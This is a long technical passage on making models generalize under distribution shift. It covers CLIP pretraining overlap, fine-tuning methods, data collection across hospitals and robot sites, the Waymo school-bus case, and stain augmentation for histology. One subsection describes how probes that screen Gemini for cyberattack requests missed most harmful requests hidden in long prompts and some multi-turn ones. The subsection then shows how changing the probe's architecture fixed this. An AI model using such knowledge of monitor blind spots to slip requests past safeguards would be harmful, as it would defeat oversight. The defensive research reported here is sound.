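Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether such overlap explains CLIP's results. They combined about 200 million LAION images with ImageNet. For each test sketch, they then removed every training image that resembled it more closely than the nearest ImageNet training image did, 8.3 million images in total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. The trend across ImageNet models predicts about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so the CLIP model's effective robustness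 was still about 31 points.

A year later, a group with the same lead author challenged the conclusion that this was real generalization to a new style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier procedure removed close matches but left many other sketches, paintings and cartoons. After a training set was pruned this way for six test sets at once, renditions still made up at least 6.4% of it.

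This time they removed the whole style. They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. The result was a set of 57 million natural images with hardly any renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which contained images from the wrong domain. Then they compared CLIP models trained on equally large sets:

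| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. Adding more natural images didn't close the relative gap, which stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images. But models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

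The two results are compatible. On this evidence, pretraining data need to include the same general kind of image as the target images, but not near-copies of them. The pretraining data for the tumor detector's backbone may well need to include slides with stains as dark as the fifth hospital's, but probably don't need to include slides from that hospital. The total number of images in a pretraining dataset is a poor guide to whether it includes such dark-stained slides.

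### DomainBed, split by what the backbone had learned

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examine the question in fine-tuned models, using five image collections from DomainBed and a CLIP model pretrained on LAION. For each target image, they found the most similar LAION image. The similarity between the two images only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning.

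A much better predictor was how well the backbone had already connected the image with its correct label. Write $\phi(x)$ for the image's features and $\tau(y)$ for the features of a text such as "a photo of a dog" that names the correct class. Before any fine-tuning, they computed the cosine similarity

$$\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\tau(y)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\tau(y)\rVert}$$

Accuracy after fine-tuning was close to zero for images with the lowest scores and close to perfect for those with high scores. Teterwak and colleagues discarded images scoring below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the image often contained the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise steeply, and classed images above that score as well learned and those below it as poorly learned.

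They then fine-tuned the backbone on the source domains with a range of methods. LP-FT trains a new final layer first and the whole network afterward. MPA averages the network's weights over the course of training. MIRO penalizes features that drift away from those of the pretrained model, and CLIPood combines weight averaging with a loss that uses the pretrained text network. The table gives average target accuracy over the five collections:

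| Method | Well learned | Poorly learned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (zero-shot) | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| LP-FT | 72.0 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO and MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Trained with target labels as well | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

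The best single method trailed a model trained with target labels by 6.3 points on well-learned images and by 18.7 points on poorly learned ones. The model trained with target labels also scored 15 points lower on the poorly learned images, so the domain shift explains only part of the drop. Some of these images are harder in any domain, for instance because the object is small.

Photos from wildlife cameras account for much of both gaps. On the poorly learned ones, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the model with target labels scored 83.2%. Averaged over the other four collections, CLIPood was 0.4 points behind on well-learned images and 7.6 points behind on poorly learned ones. So a strong backbone with careful fine-tuning nearly matched the model with target labels on the common benchmarks of photos, drawings and product pictures, at least for images it had already learned. It fell far short on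 the wildlife-camera photos, where animals are often small or badly lit and zero-shot accuracy was only 33.2%.

CORAL roughly tied with ERM in the original DomainBed study but scored slightly below it here in both groups. One of those groups was the images that pretraining doesn't cover, where an invariance objective would be most valuable.

Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) was worse on average than no fine-tuning. It lowered accuracy on four of the five datasets and raised it only on the wildlife-camera images, from 33.2% to 39.0%. Fine-tuning on the source domains evidently damaged features that already worked in the target domain.

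### Failures that pretraining can't repair

Even a backbone that covers the target well can't fix every kind of failure. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, propose as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs missing from the fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases in those data.

Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression, a model with one weight per feature. It predicts a label $y$ of 1 or −1 from the sign of $w\cdot x$, and gradient descent minimizes

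$$\sum_{i}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\right)$$

over the source examples. Suppose that the source inputs vary only within some subspace $W$ of all possible directions. The gradient is a weighted sum of source inputs, so every training step changes the weights only within $W$. Any part of the initial weights perpendicular to $W$ stays as it was. If the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, training ends at

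$$\hat w=w_S^*+\text{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\text{init}}$$

Here $w_S^*$ depends only on the source data. Pretraining has its effect through the second term, which is the perpendicular part of the starting weights.

Suppose a tumor detector uses two features, cell shape and stain darkness, and a positive score means tumor. All source patches have the same stain, with darkness 0, so training sets the weight on shape to 2 but never changes the weight on darkness. A healthy patch with shape −1 scores −2 at the source hospitals. At a new hospital, darkness is 2. If the darkness weight started at 1.5, the same tissue scores −2 + 2 × 1.5 = 1, and the detector raises a false alarm. If pretraining had left that weight at 0.1, the score would be −1.8, and the detector would still correctly classify the tissue as healthy.

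Now suppose darkness does vary in the source, and tumor patches tend to be darker because of how one hospital prepared its slides. Training then sets the darkness weight from this biased data. Every starting point leads to the same detector, so a better backbone has no effect.

Deep networks don't follow this theorem exactly, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on altered versions of ImageNet. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to two shifts in which the target contained nothing new. In one, a color tint was correlated with the class in the source but not in the target, and in the other, the class frequencies changed. Pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to two other shifts, one that added tints absent from the source and one that turned the images upside down.

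Natural shifts gave similar results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained from scratch. On sketches, some pretrained models were far above the trend. On ImageNetV2, which looks much like ImageNet, the highest effective robustness was 1.8 points, although the largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss a partial exception from earlier work on language models, where pretraining did help against a shortcut, apparently because pretrained models learned more from the few training examples that contradicted it. A good backbone therefore helps against the stain shortcut, but only if the source set contains some light-stained tumors and some dark healthy tissue.

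Since pretraining and methods against bias address different failures, it makes sense to combine them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this on the land-use dataset, where the target images come from later years and models do worst in underrepresented regions. They fine-tuned a CLIP backbone and then retrained only its final layer on data with equal numbers from each region. Each step helped by itself, mostly on different images, and the combination helped most. (Their measure was accuracy in the worst region, which may be why they saw a benefit from pretraining on a dataset where Ramanujan and colleagues report no separate trend line.)

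Another option is to replace the biased data with a small clean set. The example is a collection of celebrity portraits called CelebA, in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A model trained to recognize blond hair can use gender as a shortcut and fail on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a substitute training set:

1. Pick a few portraits, all of women.
2. Edit a copy of each so that blond hair becomes another color, or the reverse, and leave everything else unchanged.
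3. Fine-tune a pretrained CLIP model on the originals and the edited copies.

Age, hairstyle and background now occur equally often with both labels, so none of them predicts the label. Fine-tuning on just 64 of these images produced a more robust model than fine-tuning the same backbone on all of CelebA. It also worked for men, although the set contained none, because pretraining let the model extrapolate to them. Models trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. Balancing only the numbers of men and women with each hair color worked less well than editing.

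Hair color is easy to edit, but an edited histology slide might contain traces that a model could exploit. Even so, the result means that a team with a strong backbone and a limited budget may gain more from a few hundred carefully balanced patches than from a hundred thousand that reflect one hospital's practices.

### Testing a candidate before fine-tuning

Someone choosing a pretrained model often can't inspect its training data. Nguyen and colleagues note that CLIP and several similar models rely on their developers' internal datasets. Those datasets may include public benchmarks, so a good benchmark score isn't reliable evidence of coverage. The audit sample from the new hospital is better evidence because nobody has put it on the web.

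For the tumor detector, the team can proceed as follows:

1. Collect candidate backbones, including at least one pretrained on pathology slides and one on general images.
2. Leave each backbone unchanged and train only a linear layer on its features for the source patches. Measure accuracy on held-out source patches and on half of the audit sample. For a model with a text network, also measure zero-shot accuracy and the similarity between each patch and its correct label.
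3. Look at the target patches that a candidate gets wrong and check whether they share a stain, scanner or tissue type.
4. Fine-tune the two or three best candidates in a way that protects their features, and compare them on the other half of the audit sample.

The linear layer in step 2 can pick up a bias from the source patches, so a poor target score doesn't prove that the backbone lacks useful features. Training a second linear layer on some labeled target patches helps to distinguish these two causes. If the second layer does well, the backbone has the useful features and the source data caused the poor score.

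Step 3 gives less precise results for small groups. If 50 audit patches have the dark stain and a candidate gets 60% of them right, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points. Teterwak and colleagues' cutoff of 0.21 is specific to their backbone and images, so a team using similarity scores has to find its own.

In step 4, the simplest way to protect the backbone is to train the final layer first. A new final layer starts with random weights, so its early errors cause large, mostly meaningless changes to the backbone. LP-FT avoids this by freezing the backbone until the final layer works reasonably well. In the comparison by Teterwak and colleagues, LP-FT raised average accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.3%. They used each method's recommended settings, so tuning might improve the result.

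Weight averaging helped much more. If $\theta_t$ are the network's weights after step $t$, MPA ignores the first $t_0$ steps and uses

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{T-t_0}\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\theta_t$$

as the final model. This needs memory for one more copy of the weights during training and costs nothing extra in use. It raised average accuracy by 8.1 points over ERM, and by 6 points on poorly learned images. A similar method, SWAD, uses the loss on source data to decide which steps to average. It scored 51.1% on poorly learned images, against 53.0% for MPA, and Teterwak and colleagues suspect that it overfits to the source. Adding MIRO's penalty to MPA brought the average over all images to 77.7%, almost level with CLIPood.

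A reasonable default is therefore to train the final layer first, then fine-tune all layers with weight averaging, and add a penalty for drifting features if it helps on the audit sample. None of these steps removes a shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also trained the final layer first, and their models still had almost no effective robustness when the target data contained no new kinds of input.

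These percentages come from older CLIP models. Newer backbones, such as Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's DINOv3 (both from 2025), may cover more kinds of image, and the fine-tuning methods could rank differently on them. The team can run the same test on any of them in an afternoon, because a frozen backbone processes each patch only once. If every candidate fails on the dark-stained patches, even with a linear layer trained on target labels, a different fine-tuning method probably won't help, and the team should label more patches with that stain.

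## Collecting labeled data for the conditions of use

A team with money for more labels can buy more slides from the hospitals it already works with, or a few slides from each of many new ones. In the land-use and animal-species tasks of Sagawa and colleagues, adding labeled images raised accuracy far more than adding the same images without labels, but those experiments don't show how to divide a budget between more sites and more data per site. The clearest evidence on that choice comes from robotics, where researchers can decide how many places to visit and how much to record in each.

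### More examples or more places

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) varied the two separately. The researchers recorded people using a hand-held gripper for simple tasks, such as pouring water into a mug or setting a computer mouse on its pad, and trained a robot to imitate these *demonstrations*. They tested it in eight new places with unfamiliar bottles or mice. Testers gave points for each step, scaled so that a perfect run scores 1.

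The main experiment had 32 training places, each with its own object. Adding places kept raising the score, while adding demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 places, the score leveled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per place. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made hardly any difference with 16.

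The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of places $N$:

$$1-\text{score}=\beta N^{-a}$$

For the mouse task, the researchers measured a score of 0.933 with 32 places and predicted that 0.99 would take 1,191. A curve through those two points has $\beta\approx 0.41$ and $a\approx 0.53$, so doubling the number of places removes about 30% of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes almost four times as many places. The prediction of 1,191 may be optimistic. Nobody had tested it when the study came out, and the researchers fitted their curve to only six points, too few to estimate a floor below which the gap wouldn't fall.

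To see what this means for a budget, suppose that setting up in a new place takes 30 minutes, each demonstration takes one minute, and the team has 2,560 minutes. These three plans use up the time exactly:

| Places | Demonstrations in each | Total demonstrations | Score on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 290 | 2,320 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 50 | 1,600 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 10 | 640 | 0.95, if 10 per place were enough |

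The first plan produces the most data but the worst-performing robot. The third is risky because 10 demonstrations per place is far below the 50 at which the score leveled off. It could still produce the best robot, because in a related experiment with a single object, more places raised the score even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. A small pilot would show whether it does.

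More generally, if a new site costs $F$, each example costs $c$, and examples stop helping at about $K$ per site, a budget $B$ pays for

$$N=\frac{B}{F+cK}$$

sites. For hospitals, $F$ includes contracts and data exports and may be much larger than the cost of labeling, so it makes sense to label somewhat past the point where the curve flattens before paying for another site. As in the audit sample, $K$ should count patients and not patches. The exponent from the mouse task won't carry over to histology. A team with data from ten or so hospitals can estimate its own by training on one, two, four and eight of them and testing on the rest.

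*π0.5* (2025), on a household robot from Physical Intelligence, repeats the comparison on a larger scale. The researchers trained models on data from 3 to 104 locations, with the same number of distinct samples for each model, so that only the variety changed. Performance in mock homes outside the training data generally improved with more locations. With 104 locations, the robot did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes. The control model's performance is the kind of ceiling that the audit in the new hospital is meant to estimate.

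That result depended on the rest of the training mix, which included data from other types of robot and from the web. A model trained only on the mobile-robot data from the 104 locations did much worse. The mouse-and-mug study also found that collected data couldn't replace pretraining. On the water-pouring task, a pretrained vision network scored 0.90 after full fine-tuning, and the same architecture trained from scratch scored 0.03. The pretrained network scored 0.00 when frozen, so the quick test of frozen backbones recommended for the tumor detector would have ruled out a very good backbone here.

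More data from the same conditions can also fail to help when the target differs too much from all of them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, trained small networks to tell birds from cats, using upright images and images rotated by 60 degrees. More training images steadily reduced the error on slightly rotated test images. At large angles the error stayed high, and at some training sizes it rose. They argue that more data helps when the target resembles some mixture of the training conditions, but isn't guaranteed to help otherwise. For the tumor detector, this favors adding data from the hospital with the darkest stain or the oldest scanner rather than from another typical hospital.

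### The collection loop

When the team knows where the detector will work, it can aim its collection at the failures:

1. Group the errors in the audit sample by stain, scanner, tissue type and patient group, and look for a group, or *slice*, with a high error rate.
2. Find out why the detector fails there. The cause may be missing training data, but it may also be a software fault, a disputed label or a person's mistake.
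3. Collect and label examples of the slice from several sites, with both tumor and healthy tissue in each.
4. Retrain on the old and new data together, with several seeds.
5. Test on sites that contributed nothing in step 3, and check that accuracy on the other slices hasn't fallen.

The size of a slice matters as much as its error rate. If 20% of patches have the dark stain, and the detector misclassifies 40% of those and 8% of the others, its total error is 14.4%. Reducing the error on dark patches to 15% would lower the total by 5 percentage points, while a perfect score on all the other patches would lower it by only 6.4.

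A team can easily weaken step 5 by accident. If it picks its next slice by looking at errors on the test hospitals, those hospitals become part of the development data, and the team needs new test hospitals for the next round.

### School buses in Austin

A public case from 2025 and 2026 shows how hard it can be to correct a system's failures with data from deployment. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but Waymo's robotaxis kept passing such buses in Austin. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the cars would slow down or stop and then drive on. The evidence came from the school district, which had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

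Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and said that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but violations continued. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*), Waymo described joint data collection on "various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing the results. That is the third step of the loop, but the statement doesn't show that Waymo retrained a model on the data. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test.

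More pictures of buses might not have prevented one later incident. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus, and several human drivers went past. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Better training data might have made the query unnecessary, but the immediate mistake was the assistant's. Classifying the incident as "failed to recognize a bus" would have led to collecting the wrong data. A parking lot may also have been too simple a test site, since it had no commuters driving past the bus.

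In November 2026, the US car-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says that most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported finishing the software fix. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. Later fixes may have worked, but schools were closed for part of that period and the figure comes from Waymo.

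### When a second hospital makes the model worse

Adding training data can harm a model even when the data come from a place where it will be used. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray models on images from one hospital system, with and without images from a second. Four public collections and nine labels gave them 108 combinations. They tested the models on both hospitals and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups (patients with and without the disease at each hospital). Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 43% of the combinations, and in 51% when they kept the total number of images constant.

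They trace most of the harm to differences in how common the disease is. For the tumor detector, imagine that 40% of patches from hospital A contain tumor but only 5% of those from hospital B. Some patches show a faint pattern that is four times as common in tumor as in healthy tissue, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of tumor by four:

$$\text{A: }\frac{0.40}{0.60}\times 4\approx 2.67,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 4\approx 0.21$$

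These odds correspond to probabilities of 73% and 17%. A detector trained on both hospitals can recognize each one by its stain, and ordinary training rewards it for giving a different probability at each, because both are correct for the source data. With a cutoff of 50%, it flags the pattern at A and ignores it at B, so it misses every tumor at B that shows only this pattern. A detector trained on A alone would have flagged those patches, but with more false alarms. The harm is greater at a third hospital whose stain looks like B's but where 40% of patches contain tumor, because the detector gives the pattern a probability of 17% there when the correct figure is 73%.

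The X-ray models seem to have done something similar. In 37 of the 47 combinations where the second hospital's data did harm, accuracy rose in the groups that a guess based on the hospital would get right and fell in the groups it would get wrong. Compton and colleagues also found that features from networks trained only to predict disease could be used to identify the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals that weren't in the training data.

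How much a model uses this cue depends on the disease. Additional data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts, which are relatively easy to see, and often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see. For most diseases, the harm was greater when a lower share of the added hospital's patients had the disease. Some of this harm may come from using a single cutoff, since worst-group accuracy depends heavily on where the cutoff is set. A team could correct that by setting a separate cutoff for each hospital, but only for hospitals it knows something about.

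The obvious remedy is to balance the data by discarding healthy examples from the hospital with less disease, but this can remove most of that hospital's data. If B supplied 1,000 patches, 50 with tumor and 950 without, matching A's 40% means keeping 75 healthy patches and discarding 875. Among the 47 harmful combinations, balancing improved the two-hospital model in 45, but it beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33 of those. Where the second hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 combinations, probably because of the lost data. Balancing helped most when disease rates differed widely. A team that hasn't collected its data yet can avoid discarding any by asking every hospital for tumor and healthy tissue in the same proportions, or by scanning the same slides on both hospitals' machines.

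### Similar sources or varied ones

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied which hospitals' data are worth adding to a training set. They predicted deaths in intensive care with records from 12 US hospitals, using 1,500 patient stays from each for training. To measure how far a candidate hospital is from the target, they trained a classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart. The proxy distance in feature alignment also uses such a classifier, but they gave theirs the labels as well as the inputs. Their distance is the average probability the classifier assigns to the candidate's records being from the candidate, which ranges from about 0.5 for similar hospitals to nearly 1 for very different ones.

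For one target hospital, a logistic regression trained on its own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. But the distance is only a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, its correlation with the change in AUC from training on one and testing on the other was −0.30, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex and race didn't predict the change significantly. Although adding the three closest hospitals raised the overall AUC, accuracy in the worst-off patient group fell from 0.750 to 0.500, which Shen and colleagues suspect is due to small samples.

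Similar sources suited Shen and colleagues, who wanted the best model for one hospital and already had data from it, while variety suited the robots, which had to work in homes that nobody had chosen yet. The labels also varied more between hospitals than between homes. The right way to pick up a mug is much the same in every kitchen, but one of the 12 hospitals had a death rate of 1.9% and others had rates between 5% and 10%. A developer building for one known hospital should therefore start with similar sources. One who sells to any hospital should look for variety and make sure that no source can serve as a proxy for a diagnosis.

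### Data and architecture in language-model safety classifiers

Developers of large language models face the same choices when they train classifiers to detect dangerous requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on *probes* meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They require little extra computation because the model computes those activations anyway.

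The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, but users can send prompts of up to about a million tokens (pieces of words), such as a whole codebase with one request attached. This table compares two ways of handling the shift:

| Probe | Training data | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | No long prompts | 87.88% | 0.0% |
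| Attention probe | Long prompts included | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling-window probe | No long prompts | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Training on long prompts solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. A change of architecture did nearly as well without any new data. The attention probe gives each token $j$ a score $v_j$ and a weight $a_j$, and takes the weighted average over the entire prompt. The new probe takes that average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one:

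$$\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_jv_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j}$$

Averaging with equal weights can hide a short harmful request in a long prompt. If 20 tokens of a harmful request score 10 and the other 899,980 tokens score −1, the average over the prompt is −0.9998, but the highest window scores 10. A tumor detector that averages patch scores over a whole slide would miss a small metastasis for the same reason, and labeling more slides would be a slow way to fix it.

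Taking the maximum token score can cause false alarms on longer prompts, because they have more tokens that could score high by accident. One probe that kept the highest-scoring single tokens flagged every harmful long prompt, but also 44% of ordinary ones.

Adding a condition to the training data didn't always solve the problem either. All three probes in the table were trained on examples of conversations that become harmful over several turns, yet they missed 26% to 36% of such conversations in the test. The test conversations differed from the training ones, so the training examples may have been too narrow. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both diverse data and the right architecture. Their experiments separate the effects of the two only for long prompts in one domain, and many of the differences between their best probes are within the margin of error.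 The overall test error also showed little sign of failures in particular conditions. It was 3.53% for the attention probe, which missed most of the harmful long prompts, and 2.64% for the rolling-window probe. The gap is small because the formula gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses.

Another approach is to generate data for conditions that real traffic rarely contains. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generates training examples from a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, with harmless examples as a main component. Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones play the same role as dark-stained healthy tissue: they keep the classifier from treating a topic as proof of danger. But covering more kinds of harm with one classifier can have drawbacks. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers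 on 32,460 examples from 15 categories and found that different kinds of threat interfered with each other inside a single model. Sending each request to a specialized classifier worked better, including on data from outside the training domains.

### Rare cases, privacy, cost and surprises

Random sampling is an inefficient way to collect rare cases. If one slide in 10,000 has some unusual artifact, finding 50 takes about 500,000 slides. A team can instead search an unlabeled archive for images with similar features and have experts label only the candidates. Testing for rare failures also takes many encounters. If a system fails in a share $p$ of encounters, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% at about $n=3/p$. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails at fewer than one school bus in 1,000 therefore takes about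 3,000 encounters without a failure. A four-hour test in a parking lot can reveal a fault but is far too short to show that it has been fixed.

Privacy rules limit which sites can contribute data. Shen and colleagues note that hospitals need years of planning before they can pool their data. Removing personal details makes sharing easier, but if this also removes the hospital's identity, the team can no longer check whether the site predicts disease. A coded site number would be enough for this check.

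Costs rise fastest for the conditions that are hardest to process or label, such as million-token prompts, which is a reason to look for a cheaper fix, like a different way of combining scores, before collecting the data.

Developers can't plan to collect data for conditions that nobody has thought of. They list slices based on past errors and what they can imagine, and the rules they write for synthetic data have the same limit. Collecting from more varied sites will capture some unexpected conditions by chance, which is another reason to favor many sites over many examples. For the remaining cases, the system has to detect its own uncertainty and pass the decision to someone else. That handoff can still fail, as it did on January 12, when the Waymo car asked a person who gave the wrong answer.

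## Training for invariance to a known nuisance: augmentation and matched pairs

Adding slides from more hospitals varies the stains and scanners, but also the patients, procedures and labeling habits. If the audit has already pointed to the stain or the scanner, the team can instead show the model the same tissue with different stains or scanners and train it to treat these versions alike. The stain is called a *nuisance* because it changes the image without changing the correct answer.

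### Matching two versions of one patch

Feature alignment methods such as DANN compare all the features from one hospital with all those from another. Suppose we have pairs instead, each with a patch $x$ and a second image $x'$ of the same tissue in another stain. The penalty can then be

$$E\left[\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert^2\right]$$

which is zero when every patch has the same features as its own partner. The partner of a tumor patch always shows the same tumor. Unlike whole-domain matching, this penalty therefore forces no errors when class frequencies differ, and it never rewards matching tumor with healthy tissue.

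As with CORAL, the backbone could minimize the penalty by mapping every image to the same point, so training also needs the usual label loss or a contrastive loss.

### Augmentation

Data augmentation is the simplest way to train on pairs, because software makes the second version. If $t$ is a random alteration that leaves the label correct, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_t\left[\ell(f(t(x_i)),y_i)\right]$$

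There is no separate penalty. A model that relies on color gets some of the recolored copies wrong, and this raises its ordinary loss.

For histology, the alteration can imitate a real change of stain. Pathologists usually color tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, describe how to separate the two. Each pixel's brightness $I$, on a scale up to $I_0=255$, gives an optical density that is roughly a sum of the two dyes' contributions:

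$$-\ln\frac{I}{I_0}\approx i_H s_H+i_E s_E$$

Here $s_H$ and $s_E$ are the dyes' colors, and $i_H$ and $i_E$ are their amounts in that pixel. Changing the amounts makes the stain stronger or weaker without moving the cells. If both amounts double, a pixel with brightness 64 drops to 16. *Stain normalization* uses the same kind of decomposition to match every image to one reference stain, both in training and in deployment.

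The hard part is deciding what to randomize. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) points out that some features that vary between domains are useful in all of them. The backgrounds of wildlife photos differ from camera to camera, and details like the number of trees are irrelevant, but an elephant is more likely in a savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. In the tumor data, stain color is a nuisance, but the hospitals also differ in how advanced their patients' cancers are, and the tissue features associated with later stages help to recognize tumor.

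Gao and colleagues therefore randomize only the features that vary by domain and say nothing about the label. For the wildlife photos, they cut out each animal and paste it onto backgrounds from cameras that also recorded that species. For recordings of birdsong, they paste each call onto other recordings from the same region and vary the loudness. To check that the restriction matters, they also tried pasting onto any background. These are macro F1 scores on new cameras and microphones:

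| Training | Wildlife photos | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Pasting onto any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Pasting only onto suitable backgrounds | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Most of the gain on the photos came from varying the background at all, while for the birds the restriction to one region added about 4 of the 10 points. The targeted version beat every alternative tested, including DANN, CORAL and IRM, on both datasets and on the tumor patches.

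They also prove, for a linear model of the data, how the error depends on the number of training domains $D$. Let $p$ be the number of features that vary by domain, and let $C$ be the extra error of a model that ignores all of them, compared with the best possible model. With unlimited data from each domain, and fewer domains than such features, ordinary training has an expected extra error of at least

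$$C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

Generic alterations such as flipping the image don't improve on this. Randomizing everything that varies by domain gives an extra error of exactly $C$, however many domains there are. With targeted augmentation, the extra error shrinks roughly like $(\log D)/D$, because knowledge about the nuisance makes up for missing domains. For the feature counts used in the simulations (5 useful and 500 irrelevant features that vary by domain) and 200 training domains, the bounds give an extra error of at least 60% of $C$ for ordinary training and at most about 6% for targeted augmentation.

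Augmentation raises scores less when the backbone is better. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, targeted augmentation raised the wildlife score from 43.5 to 45.5, a third of the earlier gain. Accuracy at the new hospital rose only from 96.0% to 97.1%, but that removed more than a quarter of the remaining errors.

### How strongly pathology backbones encode the hospital

Instead of training a backbone, many pathology teams now download a *foundation model*, a large backbone pretrained on up to several million slides, and train a small classifier on its frozen features. Schoenpflug and colleagues note that stain augmentation and normalization have less influence in this setup, because the classifier is limited by the features it receives. They tested 306 classifiers for detecting a genetic defect in colorectal tumors, under the original stain and four simulated ones. Across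 stains, AUC varied by 0.007 for the most stable classifier and by 0.079 for the least stable. The correlation between AUC and this variation was only −0.22, so a classifier's accuracy was a poor predictor of its stability.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined the features that ten foundation models produced for 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centers. A simple classifier on the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the center with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with only 83.0%. When patches were labeled by their nearest neighbors in Phikon-v2's feature space, the closest neighbors responsible for a wrong label came from the patch's own center more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

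The *robustness index* (RI) turns this into a score. For each patch, find its $k$ nearest neighbors. Let $SO$ be the number with the same class from another center, and $OS$ the number with another class from the same center, both added up over all patches. Then

$$\text{RI}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

Suppose a tumor patch from hospital A has 11 neighbors. Six are tumor patches from A, three are tumor patches from other hospitals, one is healthy tissue from A and one is healthy tissue from elsewhere. Only the three and the one count, because only there do tissue and hospital pull in different directions. If all patches were like this one, the index would be 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. An index of 1 means that tissue always wins and 0 that the hospital always wins. (De Jong and colleagues used an earlier version, the number of same-class neighbors divided by the number of same-center ones, so their figures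 aren't comparable.)

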